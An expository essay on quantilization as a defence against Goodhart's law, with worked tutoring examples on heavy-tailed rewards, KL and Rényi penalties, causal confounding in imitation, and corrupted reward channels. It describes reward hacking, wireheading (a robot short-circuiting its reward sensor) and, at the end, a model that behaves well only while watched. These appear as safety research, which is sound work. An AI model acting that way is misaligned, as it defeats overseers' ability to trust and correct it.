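Like a quantilizer's cap, the KL penalty keeps the system close to a trusted distribution. But Kwa and colleagues proved that it can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the base model, then for any average proxy reward, however high, there is a policy that achieves it with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

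Making very high scores slightly more common produces such a policy. For example, if the base model scores above t with probability 1/t³, the new policy could raise this probability to 10/t.

| Threshold t | Chance under base model | Chance under new policy | Gain in average score | KL | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 | 10 million |
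| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 | 10¹³ |

Moving the threshold further out keeps the gain and almost eliminates the KL penalty. KL uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, so even a ratio of 10¹³ gives a penalty of only about 30, and the policy incurs it once in 100,000 answers. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution, the same gain would need a KL of at least 112.5.

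A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can't use this trick, because the ratio can't exceed 10 for any action. It could raise the chance of a score above 1,000 to at most 1 in 100 million, which would add about 0.000015 to its average score.

If V has a light tail, a policy with a tiny KL has nearly the same average V as the base model, so the apparent gain is error. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post, points out that this failure would be hard to notice because the policy almost always behaves like the base model. The post recommends either a bounded reward or a cap on the probability ratio, as in a quantilizer. But bounding the reward can create a new error. Kwa and colleagues note that a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

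If the chance of an error above t falls only as fast as 1/t, the average error is infinite, so the cap puts no limit on the quantilizer's average error. Even then, a quantilizer may do well on V if the error is independent of V, because overestimating V by an infinite amount on average doesn't mean losing an infinite amount of V.

The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on how training proceeds. They tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails, with one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-reward input they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13. Those models are from 2024 or earlier, and Kwa and colleagues expect heavier tails where rewards depend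 on real-world outcomes, such as financial returns.

### Between KL and the cap

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, studied a family of penalties that includes both KL and the cap. The Rényi divergence of order s is

D_s = (1/(s − 1))·log Σ P(a)^s·γ(a)^(1 − s).

As s approaches 1, the divergence of order s becomes KL. At s = 2 it is log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the measure in *Correlated Proxies*. As s goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. A quantilizer caps that ratio at 1/q, so D_∞ ≤ log(1/q). For the two policies in the table above, the divergence of order 2 rises from about 11.5 to 18.4 as the threshold moves out, while KL falls.

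The best policy under a Rényi limit discards every action with U below some threshold and weights each remaining action by γ × (U − threshold)^(1/(s − 1)). As s grows, the exponent approaches zero, so the second factor approaches 1 for every remaining action and the policy approaches the quantilizer's rule.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit of any order above 1 bounds how far the average proxy reward can rise when the tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This doesn't cover power laws, which have heavier tails. In general, Hölder's inequality implies that a limit of order 2 controls the average hidden cost if the average squared cost is finite, whereas the cap requires only a finite average cost.

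They also trained a small language model on rewards whose tails they had made heavier by raising the scores to powers of up to 10, and used a stronger reward model to judge the results. Under a KL penalty, the judge's scores rose and then collapsed, but under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 they mostly rose and levelled off. The same pattern appeared when they trained a model to find nonsense text that fooled a reward model. However, they gave the penalty the same weight at every order, and the Rényi divergence of a given policy never falls as the order rises, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty. The experiments did not include the cap itself. Raising the scores to a power would not have affected a quantilizer, because it leaves their ranking unchanged.

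The cap also limits what a system can achieve. According to a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, χ² penalties are useful mainly when the base policy is already capable, because the new policy can't be vastly more likely than the base policy to reach any outcome. A quantilizer is restricted in the same way, but more strictly.

### Is heavy-tailed noise still regressional?

Thomas and Kwa describe their independent, heavy-tailed case as regressional Goodhart. The error has the same distribution for every action and selecting for high scores favours noise, which fits Garrabrant's definition. But the simple model in Manheim and Garrabrant has normal noise, and they class an error that is distributed differently from what the designers assumed as model insufficiency, a form of extremal Goodhart. Garrabrant also distinguished the two effects by noting that the extremal one disappears when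 the proxy and goal are jointly normal. The collapse under heavy tails is extremal by that test.

Whether the problem is only regressional or also extremal seems to depend on what the designers believed. If the tutoring service knows that 1% of scores are wildly wrong, it has made no mistake about the relation between U and V, and its problem is regressional. If it assumed normal noise because it had only seen ordinary errors, its model fails at extreme scores, so the problem is also extremal. In both cases it should drop the advice to take the highest score, which is safe only if expected V keeps rising with U.

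Several commenters doubted that independent noise is a good model of the main danger. One argued that people worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. For example, an expert's rating of a proposal may be reliable unless the proposal is skillfully manipulative. Another objected to calling the result catastrophic when V only returns to its starting point. One author replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", where a model loses a skill it had learned. The author also agreed that extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall.

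## Does it help against extremal Goodhart, where extreme scores mislead?

Garrabrant's original post recommends quantilization for only one of the four effects, extremal Goodhart. Garrabrant advises choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it falls in a very different domain from the one where the designers learned the proxy. A quantilizer does this well as long as the total probability of misleading actions under γ is much smaller than q. If q is lowered to around that probability, the quantilizer fails, sometimes abruptly, and the designers usually don't know what that probability is.

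### Why staying close to γ helps

Garrabrant's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres. Height is correlated with basketball skill among ordinary players, but Wadlow's height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. A team that always chose the tallest person available would have chosen him, while a team that chose at random from the tallest 1% almost certainly would not.

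Such people are too rare to disturb the correlation between height and skill, so the correlation does not reveal them. Their rarity also protects the quantilizer, which can multiply the probability of picking one by at most 1/q.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, also describes quantilization as a way to deal with extremal Goodhart. In Kosoy's account, γ marks the domain where the proxy works well, such as the choices people ordinarily make. Kosoy sets up the problem as a game in which the agent's best strategy is to quantilize. The agent picks a distribution over actions, and an opponent then decides which actions carry a hidden harm, subject to a limit on the average harm under γ.

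This only works if the proxy is reliable in the region γ covers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats limited data as a separate source of misspecification, because a finite sample specifies the learned objective on only part of the input space. If the tutoring service trained its program on one school's students and took γ from another school's teachers, even ordinary plans could be outside the range the program had learned.

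*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a proxy that looks good under γ but fails at its highest scores. In the example, a language model can give three answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Probability under γ | Proxy U | Goal V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

Under γ, the correlation between U and V is 0.88. However, a maximiser always gives the hack, which has a V of 0.4, while imitation averages 0.74. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 gives the good answer 96% of the time and the hack 4% of the time, so its average V is 0.88.

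### When the model is too simple

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate model insufficiency with a low-degree polynomial fitted in a region where the higher-order terms are small. Selection then moves towards a region where those terms matter.

Suppose the teachers' plans average 2.5 hours of study a day, with a standard deviation of 0.75 hours, so about 95% of them fall between one and four hours. Suppose the real effect of h hours is

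V = 50 + 4.8h − 0.4h².

The straight line that best fits the teachers' plans is U = 52.3 + 2.8h. Between one and four hours, the line and the curve differ by at most 0.7 marks, which is too small a difference to notice given the ordinary variation between students.

| Rule | Average hours | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 2.5 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 3.8 | 63.0 | 62.5 |
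| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 4.5 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Always sixteen hours | 16 | 97.1 | 24.4 |

A maximiser that could assign up to sixteen hours of study would assign sixteen, and its students would learn far less than under imitation. The quantilizer gets most of the available benefit, since no amount of study gives a V above 64.4. Lowering q continues to help until q is a few millionths, because very few teachers propose more than the ideal six hours.

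The error also grows gradually as q falls, from an average overestimate of 0.5 marks at q = 0.1 to 1.4 marks at q = 0.01. If the service lowered q in steps and checked what its students learned at each step, it could notice the gap widening and fit a better curve. *Embedded Agency* relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation (estimating within the range of the data) and extrapolation (estimating beyond it). With a moderate q, the service mostly interpolates.

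### When the relation breaks

A change of regime may come without such a warning. Suppose U follows a standard normal distribution under γ, and V equals U for scores up to 3 and U − 50 for scores above 3. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's rule with a break at a = 3, where x = 0 and y = −50.

Only 0.135% of γ lies beyond the break, so the average hidden cost under imitation is 50 × 0.00135 = 0.0675. All of it falls on the highest-ranked actions, which makes the cost bound exact. As long as q is at least 0.00135,

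E_Q[V] = E_Q[U] − 0.0675/q.

| Fraction kept, q | Average U | Chance of an action beyond the break | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.135% | −0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.27% | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.35% | 1.08 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 13.5% | −4.1 |
| 0.00135 | 3.28 | 100% | −46.7 |

Moderate selection improves on imitation, but strong selection is disastrous. Ordinary data would probably not reveal the danger of strong selection in advance. A trial of 200 actions drawn from γ has a 76% chance of including none beyond the break, and the proxy would then look perfect.

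Lowering q in steps is also less safe here, because each step seems to be an improvement until a bad action comes up. The harmless actions average 1.73 at q = 0.1 and 2.57 at q = 0.01, but including the bad actions lowers these averages to 1.08 and −4.1. At q = 0.1, a designer has about an even chance of seeing 50 decisions without a bad one. Encouraged by that, the designer might move to q = 0.01, where the first bad action comes after about seven decisions on average. *Embedded Agency* warns about this kind of sudden failure.

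An agent with correct beliefs about the break would avoid it without quantilizing, just as correct beliefs about noise solve the regressional problem. *Embedded Agency* argues that this remedy is even less dependable here. The agent's search would favour proposals that look good under its particular beliefs, which are the ones it is most likely to misjudge. A human judge would have the same weakness.

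### Choosing q

Stuart Armstrong described how a quantilizer can fail even when the general approach is sound. It keeps too many mediocre actions if q is too large, as at q = 0.5 in the table. If q is too small, most or all of the actions it keeps do great hidden harm, as at q = 0.00135.

Armstrong also considered a proxy whose high scores all come with a large loss in V. Suppose the break were at 1 instead of 3, so that about 16% of γ lay beyond it. Imitation would then average a V of −7.9, and a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would average −15.1. No choice of q would produce a good result. Armstrong concludes that in such a case the designers have chosen a terrible proxy.

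With the break at 3, the best q is about 0.13, which gives an average V of 1.11. At that q, the proxy score at the cut-off equals the average V of the actions above it. Including actions from just below the cut-off dilutes the bad actions at the top, which raises the average as long as the added actions are worth more than the average, and lowers it after that.

The calculation requires knowing the hidden cost. The next table keeps the break at 3 and changes only the loss beyond it.

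| Loss beyond the break | Best q | Average V at the best q | Average V at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.019 | 2.08 | 1.69 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| 500 | 0.68 | −0.47 | −4.99 |

The position of the break matters just as much. If it were at 4 and the loss were 50, the best q would be about 0.005. If the designers' trials included no action with a score above 3, these cases would look the same, and the designers would have to choose q without knowing which case they were in.

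*When to use quantilization* shows how the best q depends on the distribution of U under γ, assuming no action can turn out better than its proxy score. If U is nearly flat across γ, imitation (q = 1) is best, since selecting high-scoring actions risks a hidden loss for almost no gain. An intermediate q is best if some fairly common actions score much higher than average. Letting q shrink towards zero is rarely right. If γ is spread over a continuous range of actions and the average hidden loss is above zero, the worst-case loss grows as 1/q. Shrinking q would then keep helping only if expected U grew even faster, which would require an infinite average U under γ.

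*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result about how much information designers give the agent about the true reward. Unless that amount is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy causes a catastrophe. But under suitable conditions, a modest amount is enough to allow a proxy that improves on current performance, if a soft constraint keeps the agent close enough to a base distribution. The theorem shows that such a proxy and level of constraint exist, but it doesn't tell designers how to find the right level for a proxy they already have.

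Finding the right level is hard in practice too. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. It compared ordinary best-of-N, with N = 75, to a softer rule that spreads probability over several high-scoring candidates. Without selection, the robots completed their tasks safely 43.8% of the time. The better settings raised this rate by 8 to 9 percentage points, but a very soft setting lost most of the gain. No single setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations under every type of error.

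*MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method to avoid multi-step reward hacking, notes that it is hard to judge how strongly to hold a system to its initial policy, especially if the overseer can't detect reward hacking when it happens. Choosing q is difficult for the same reason, because a service that can't recognise a harmful plan even after using it can't correct q based on the plan's results.

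Armstrong suggested instead keeping the actions whose scores are within some percentage of the highest score, however rare they are under γ. This avoids including too many mediocre actions, but it makes an extremal failure more likely. The top score among 10,000 actions drawn from γ would typically be about 3.85, so every action within 20% of it would lie beyond the break at 3.

This rule works better if the task has an easy, safe solution that earns full marks. Armstrong's example is a system that gets full marks for making one paperclip, gets nothing extra for making more, and has simple machinery for the job. If one safe plan achieves nearly the top score, many similar plans probably do too. The designers could then be fairly confident that safe plans make up a good share of the high-scoring ones, because they can work out for themselves how to make a paperclip.

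### Discarding the very top

If the highest scores are the most suspicious, a quantilizer might do better to discard those too. With the break at 3, an agent that discards the top 1% of γ and samples from the next 10% never goes beyond the break. Its average V is 1.61, compared with 1.08 for an ordinary quantilizer with q = 0.1. Discarding only the top 0.1% would leave about a quarter of the bad actions but still raise average V to 1.56.

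The *AISC team report* describes a simulation in which errors were concentrated among the highest-scoring actions. The simulation mixed safe actions, whose proxy scores tracked their true values, with unsafe actions, whose scores were nearly useless. The unsafe actions made expected V fall at extreme scores, and this still happened when the agent relied on estimated beliefs.

AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent* concludes that trimming the top would probably make a system like a quantilizer safer, but proving this would require many extra assumptions. Under the standard assumption, however, trimming is a mistake. Sampling from the next 10% multiplies no action's probability by more than ten, so the bound on hidden cost is the same as for the ordinary quantilizer with q = 0.1. But average U falls from 1.75 to 1.61, which lowers the guaranteed V from 1.08 to 0.94.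 In Kosoy's game, the opponent would move the hidden cost to just below the new cut.

Jeremy Gillen, whose AI Safety Camp team produced the report, showed that a different assumption from the standard one would justify trimming. The standard assumption limits the average size of the error under γ but doesn't specify which actions are likely to have large errors. Gillen's assumption limits how improbable the true values are under the agent's own beliefs about V, where improbability is the negative logarithm of the probability density.

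Under this assumption, the true value can fall further below the agent's estimate where that estimate is less certain. If the agent's belief about V is normal with standard deviation σ, a true value d below the estimate adds d²/(2σ²) to the improbability. Suppose σ is 1 mark for an ordinary lesson plan and 10 marks for an extreme one. A shortfall of 10 marks then adds 50 for the ordinary plan but only 0.5 for the extreme one. The worst case the assumption allows can therefore include much larger losses on extreme plans. The best rule discards those plans when their high scores don't make up for the possible losses.

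This is part of a broader proposal that Gillen calls soft optimization, in which the agent may optimize more strongly when the proxy is measured to be more reliable, and optimizes less in unfamiliar situations. Gillen argues that this makes the designers' job easier, because uncertainty is simpler to learn than human values. The tutoring program would only need to become less certain as plans moved further from the ones in its data, without having to learn what sixteen hours of study does to a student.

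The argument is plausible for the sixteen-hour plan, which is obviously unlike anything the teachers propose. It is weaker for a change of regime that looks ordinary from the outside. If the program is confidently wrong about actions beyond that change, it assigns their true values an extremely low probability. But a test on examples from γ may include none of those actions, and the agent would then have no reason to trim them. Trimming also fails when the misleading scores are in the middle of the ranking, as in the AI Safety Camp team's example with several sources of error.

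### Good actions that are rare

The cap limits rare actions whether they are harmful or excellent. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised expert observers. According to Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it. Lee had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but Google DeepMind quotes him as saying that this move showed it was creative.

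If γ is the distribution of human moves and the proxy U ranks this move first, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would play it 1% of the time. It would play the move every time only if q were as low as one in ten thousand. At that setting, it would also be certain to play an equally rare blunder that U mistakenly ranked first, because the two moves would have the same probability under γ and the same rank under U. If human players would never make the move, the quantilizer would not play it at any value of q.

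*MONA* makes a similar point about the KL penalties that developers use to keep a trained model close to its initial policy. Distance from that policy isn't directly connected to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. A quantilizer's cap also limits only departure from γ. Some actions that are rare under γ are excellent, and staying close to γ doesn't help when harmful actions are common under it.

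The loss matters most when the base distribution is poor. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) observes that staying close to a reference policy limits performance unless that policy is already good enough. Weakening the constraint removes this limit but lets the system exploit errors in the proxy. A tutoring service with weak teachers would face the same choice, because a large q would keep it close to their poor plans and a small q would make it rely on predictions about plans they rarely use.

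Quantilization is therefore best suited to tasks where doing somewhat better than a competent person is enough. *When to use quantilization* lists this as a condition. The paper also requires that the human demonstrator put all the important information into either the explicit utility function or the demonstrations, and that the system not reduce the frequency of very large benefits that the proxy misses. In 2019, Carey still considered it an open question whether any important tasks meet these conditions.

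Designers could make good novel actions more common by changing γ. AlphaGo first learned from thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. If γ came from a later version, unusual but strong moves might no longer be rare, and a quantilizer could choose them often. But the designers trusted the original γ because of what they knew about human players, so they would need separate evidence that the new γ does little harm on average. That evidence is harder to get in most tasks than in Go, where a bad move can only lose a game.

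## Does it help against causal Goodhart, where acting breaks the link?

Quantilization has no special defence against causal Goodhart. It makes a harmful intervention unlikely if that intervention is rare under γ, as it does with any rare action. It can also do harm at q = 1, where it does no optimisation, if people chose their actions using information the system doesn't have.

### Selecting worlds and taking actions

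Garrabrant observed that causal Goodhart goes away if one samples a world in which the proxy is high, without doing anything to raise it. For example, picking an algorithm by its results on test inputs does not change how well it works. A quantilizer might seem immune for the same reason, since it also samples from a fixed distribution and keeps the high-scoring part.

A quantilizer carries out the actions it samples. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Suppose a diary shows that people carry umbrellas on 30% of days, and that it rains on 80% of those days and 10% of the others. Selecting umbrella days from the diary would give mostly rainy days. A quantilizer whose goal is rain and whose proxy comes from the diary would score carrying an umbrella at 0.8 and leaving it at home at 0.1. With q = 0.3, it would carry an umbrella every day, but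 it would still rain on 31% of days, because carrying an umbrella doesn't cause rain.

Checking the proxy against the diary would reveal no fault, because the diary records how often it rained on days when people happened to carry an umbrella, P(rain | umbrella) = 0.8. The machine has to use the frequency of rain when someone carries an umbrella whatever the weather, P(rain | do(umbrella)) = 0.31.

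Garrabrant did not apply this distinction to quantilizers, but it affects what the cost bound covers. V(a) is the result of doing a, so the bound covers causal failures if the designers measured the hidden cost by actually taking actions. The tutoring service's trial of plans drawn from γ would do this if the service assigned the plans to students at random. If the service only compares old plans with old results, it may find an average error of zero when the real average is large. In the umbrella case, the real average is 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.147. The bound for q = 0.3 is therefore 0.49, which equals the machine's overestimate of the chance of rain.

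A proxy learned from human judgments can have the same fault. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which robots learned rewards from people's comparisons of pairs of behaviours. In all three tasks, the learned rewards treated mere correlates as causes, even with many comparisons.

### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant do not discuss how quantilizers perform in their three causal cases (acting on a shared cause, on an intermediate step or on the proxy itself). The results below are therefore inferences from the cap and the cost bound, and the figures are invented.

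In the earlier example, test-taking skill is a shared cause of students' scores on two tests. Suppose this skill has a variance of 3 between students and each test also has a separate component with a variance of 1. The correlation between the scores is then 0.75. If the service drills test technique until the variance in the shared skill falls to 1, the correlation falls to 0.5. Students in the top tenth on the first test then beat the average on the second by 1.24 points, compared with 2.63 before. A quantilizer could choose the drilling without doing any hidden harm, but a guarantee based on the old scores would then be out of date.

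As an example of the intermediary case, suppose a fifth of the teachers' plans include relaxation training, which raises the exam score by 6 marks by calming students but adds nothing to their learning. If those plans rank first, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 chooses only from them and overestimates its plan by 6 marks. The cap doesn't protect against this because the plans are common, but that also makes the problem easy to find, since a trial of 200 plans would include about 40 of them. The trial must measure learning with something other than the exam, because calm students really do score higher on it.

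Teachers can manipulate the metric by leaking the answers. If leaking has the highest predicted score and makes up 0.2% of what teachers do, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 leaks the answers 2% of the time. If leaking makes up 15%, the quantilizer always does it, and the service would do better to imitate its teachers.

A more accurate program would not help, because leaked answers do raise scores. The protection comes entirely from how rarely teachers leak answers, not from causal understanding. A system that could represent that leaking bypasses learning could rule it out however often teachers did it.

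### Corrupted rewards

Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart in 2017. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had already formalised something close to metric manipulation in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, each state of the world has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the two differ in corrupt states. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum observed reward by standing in the shower, where the water short-circuits its reward sensor.

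The paper's first theorem is that no agent can reliably do well without some assumption about the corruption, since any agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The robot's data could mean that the reward for showering is false, or that it is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is false. The robot needs information from outside the reward signal to tell which.

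They then study a form of quantilizer. It visits every state, keeps those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. Its base distribution is uniform over states, unlike the trusted human behaviour in Taylor's version. Suppose at most a share p of the states is corrupt and high rewards are plentiful, so that at least a share 1 − δ of states passes the threshold. Setting δ = 1 − √p keeps at least a share √p of the states, so corrupt ones make up at most p/√p = √p of those kept. The agent therefore gets a true reward of at least 1 − √p with probability at least 1 − √p, which gives

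average loss ≤ 1 − (1 − √p)².

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the loss is at most about 0.06, but if 10% are corrupt, the limit rises to 0.53. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose nearly everything. An agent that uses Bayesian reasoning to correct for the corruption can too, because it does not know exactly how the observed and true rewards are related.

Rarity has to be measured over outcomes rather than individual actions. Everitt and colleagues describe a choice in which one action leads to an honest state and many others lead to a single corrupt state, so an agent that randomises over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt one. Sampling from high-reward policies fails in the same way when many routes lead to one corrupt state. If the tutoring service's teachers could leak the exam in a thousand different ways, the risk would depend on the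 total probability of all thousand.

Everitt and colleagues also speculate that a quantilizer could avoid circling in the boat race. Circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so a quantilizer could give up that 20% and choose from a large range of winning routes. They also speculate that a quantilizer might be less likely to wirehead (seize control of its own reward signal), because wireheading may take a very deliberate sequence of actions. This is plausible if γ resembles random behaviour, but less so if γ comes from capable agents that already know how to wirehead.

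### Facts that the system does not see

Imitation, the safe option so far, may be unsafe if the people whose actions γ describes relied on facts hidden from the system. Suppose a tenth of patients have a severe form of an illness, which a doctor recognises from signs that never reach the medical record. The doctor gives a strong drug to those patients only. They improve by 60 points with the drug and not at all without it. The other patients improve by 5 points without the drug and would get worse by 20 with it.

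In the record, one patient in ten gets the drug, and all who get it do very well. A system that has only the record will therefore have a γ that assigns 10% probability to giving the drug, and a proxy that scores the drug at 60 and no drug at 5.

| Rule | Patients given the drug | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 10%, all severe | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Imitation | 10%, at random | 10.5 | 2.85 |
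| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 20%, at random | 16 | 1.2 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 50%, at random | 32.5 | −3.75 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100% | 60 | −12 |

Imitation does worse than never giving the drug, which would average 4.5, and the result gets even worse as selection gets stronger. The cap holds relative to the doctor's overall rate, but it fails relative to what the doctor would do for each patient. The doctor never gives the drug to mild patients, while the imitator gives it to one in ten of them, and no finite multiple of zero reaches that rate. The γ in use is therefore different from the one the designers trusted.

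Applying this to quantilizers is an inference, but imitation learning research has studied the underlying problem directly. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) considers drones that film highway traffic and record the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front. In the paper's simplified model, a driver who sees the tail light always earns a reward of 1, while a perfect copy of the filmed behaviour earns 0.5, no better than a coin toss.

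They also prove when copying the expert is safe, given a diagram of what causes what. It is safe if the imitator sees everything the expert's choice depended on. More generally, the diagram guarantees success exactly when the imitator sees enough to account for every connection between the choice and the outcome, apart from the choice's own effect. For example, if a doctor had picked between two drugs based on which one was in stock, the imitator would not need to know which one that was, because the stock affects recovery only through the choice of drug.

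A system can make a related mistake when it interprets its own choices. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's choices, without that knowledge, picks a box at random and wins half the time. But it predicts a certain win, because every box the expert opened in its data held the prize. No value of q would help a quantilizer whose proxy came from this model, because the proxy would overestimate the chance of winning by one half for both boxes.

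Designers would make the same mistake if they built a quantilizer by the natural shortcut of training a model on records of actions and results, then generating an action conditional on a result in the top tenth. Ortega and colleagues point out that conditioning on a desired result gives the model false information about the situation it is in. In the doctor's records, the top tenth of results all come from severe patients who got the drug, so this method would lead to everyone getting the drug. Ortega and colleagues add that the damage is limited where the observations are detailed enough to reveal the hidden facts.

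### Recovering what the expert responded to

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) separates facts that only the expert saw from disturbances that nobody saw. The history of a demonstration can partly reveal what the expert saw. For example, a doctor who ordered an unusual blood test probably suspected something. The disturbances create false correlations in the demonstrations. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) handles both by using the history as an instrument, a variable that carries information about the inputs but is unrelated to the disturbance. This method beat earlier causal methods on simulated control tasks. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) extends the approach to disturbances that affect actions over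 many steps.

More information can also make imitation worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the light learns to brake when the light is on. It then fails to brake on the road, because the light comes on only after the network itself brakes.

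They also reproduce figures from an earlier driving experiment. Networks that could see the car's past path predicted unseen demonstrations better than networks that could not. When driving, however, the networks that could see the path covered only about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). This matters for quantilizers because the obvious way to check a model of γ is to compare it with unseen human choices, and that comparison can favour the worse model.

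To fix this, de Haan and colleagues train one network to act under many hypotheses about which inputs matter. They then find the right hypothesis by questioning the expert, or by letting the network act and measuring its reward. *GABRIL* (2025) instead directs the network's attention using recordings of where the human demonstrator looked.

Recent results are much better where the causal structure is available. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tested simulated robots navigating mazes. A hidden wind affected both the robots' movement and their compass readings. Methods that used every input had success rates near zero, while the new causal methods reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average. But the causal methods rely on a causal diagram to identify which inputs to ignore, such as the compass. Ignoring inputs would not recover a sign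 that the doctor saw but nobody wrote down.

Imitation can also fail because the system lacks a human's abilities. The forum post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a hypothetical AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not the way a human does. If it learns γ by copying human solutions, most of its samples will be wrong. Because of the 1/q cap, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would solve the puzzle at most ten times as often as this poor imitation.

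### Actions that change the system at scale

An action that is harmless when a few people take it can do harm when many do. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be right about today's wind, but enough windmills in one area will change the wind and make the model wrong.

Suppose a quiet reading room has seats for 5% of a town's students. Only 2% study there now, and they each learn enough to gain 10 marks. Anyone who finds the room full loses 10 marks. If this plan ranks first, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 recommends it to 20% of the students it advises. Once the service advises the whole town, only a quarter of those students find a seat, so they lose an average of 5 marks. The service predicted a gain of 10 marks, so the hidden cost is now 15 marks, although earlier trials would have found no hidden cost.

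The cost bound still holds for the new costs. The designers had measured an average hidden cost of zero, but a student who followed γ in the crowded town would face an average of 0.3 marks, and the quantilizer's average is ten times that.

The harm depends on how many students use the service, because the room overflows only when more than a sixth of them do. The cap helps because the designers know in advance how common any plan can become. With q = 0.5, at most 4% of students would go to the reading room and everyone would find a seat, whereas a maximiser would send all the students there. But the designers still have to find out which plans stop working at some frequency between the current one and the maximum the cap allows.

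### Testing the link by acting

Garrabrant recommends checking that the proxy causes the goal before acting on the proxy. Taken literally, the tutoring service would fail this test, since learning causes exam scores and not the reverse. The service needs to know whether the plans that raise predicted scores also raise learning. Assigning plans at random helps, because then a student's plan doesn't depend on anything a teacher noticed about the student. An outside teacher could then interview the students, so that leaked answers would not affect the result.

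The service should draw its test plans from the quantilizer as well as from γ. If leaks make up 0.2% of γ, a trial of 200 plans drawn from γ has a 67% chance of including none. With q = 0.1 and leaks at the top of the ranking, a trial of 200 plans drawn from the quantilizer has less than a 2% chance of including none. Neither trial would reveal overcrowding in the reading room, which happens only when the service advises a large part of the town.

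MIRI argues that the only way to avoid causal Goodhart is to get counterfactuals right, which means an agent must correctly predict the results of actions it might not take. Even a correct theory of counterfactuals may not be enough, because an agent can still learn the wrong lessons if its hypotheses don't include the true state of the world.

Everitt and colleagues offer a more limited remedy, in which the agent learns the reward of each state from other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is worth anything. They prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can judge every state either from a state known to be safe or from more than twice as many states as can be corrupt. They leave open whether quantilizing would give a stronger guarantee when these conditions only nearly hold.

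## Does it help against adversarial Goodhart, where others game the proxy?

A quantilizer partly protects against people who game the proxy. If they control only a small share of the base distribution γ, they can determine only a limited share of the quantilizer's choices, whereas a single planted action can be enough to control a maximiser. They can get around this limit by changing γ, or by changing what an action does after the designers have measured it. Quantilizing gives no protection if γ comes from a model that has aims of its own and behaves well only while people are watching.

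### Imaginary and real opponents

Taylor's proof assumes that the hidden cost averages at most k under γ. The worst case is the one an imaginary opponent would create by choosing where the cost falls within that limit, but a real opponent doesn't have to respect the limit.

The proof covers a real opponent who can act only before the designers measure k. Suppose a publisher knows how the tutoring service ranks plans, and has put flawed exercises into the workbooks of the plans most likely to rank first. The service then tries out plans drawn from γ and correctly finds an average hidden cost of 0.1 marks. With q = 0.1, it will lose at most 1 mark on average, wherever the publisher put the flaws.

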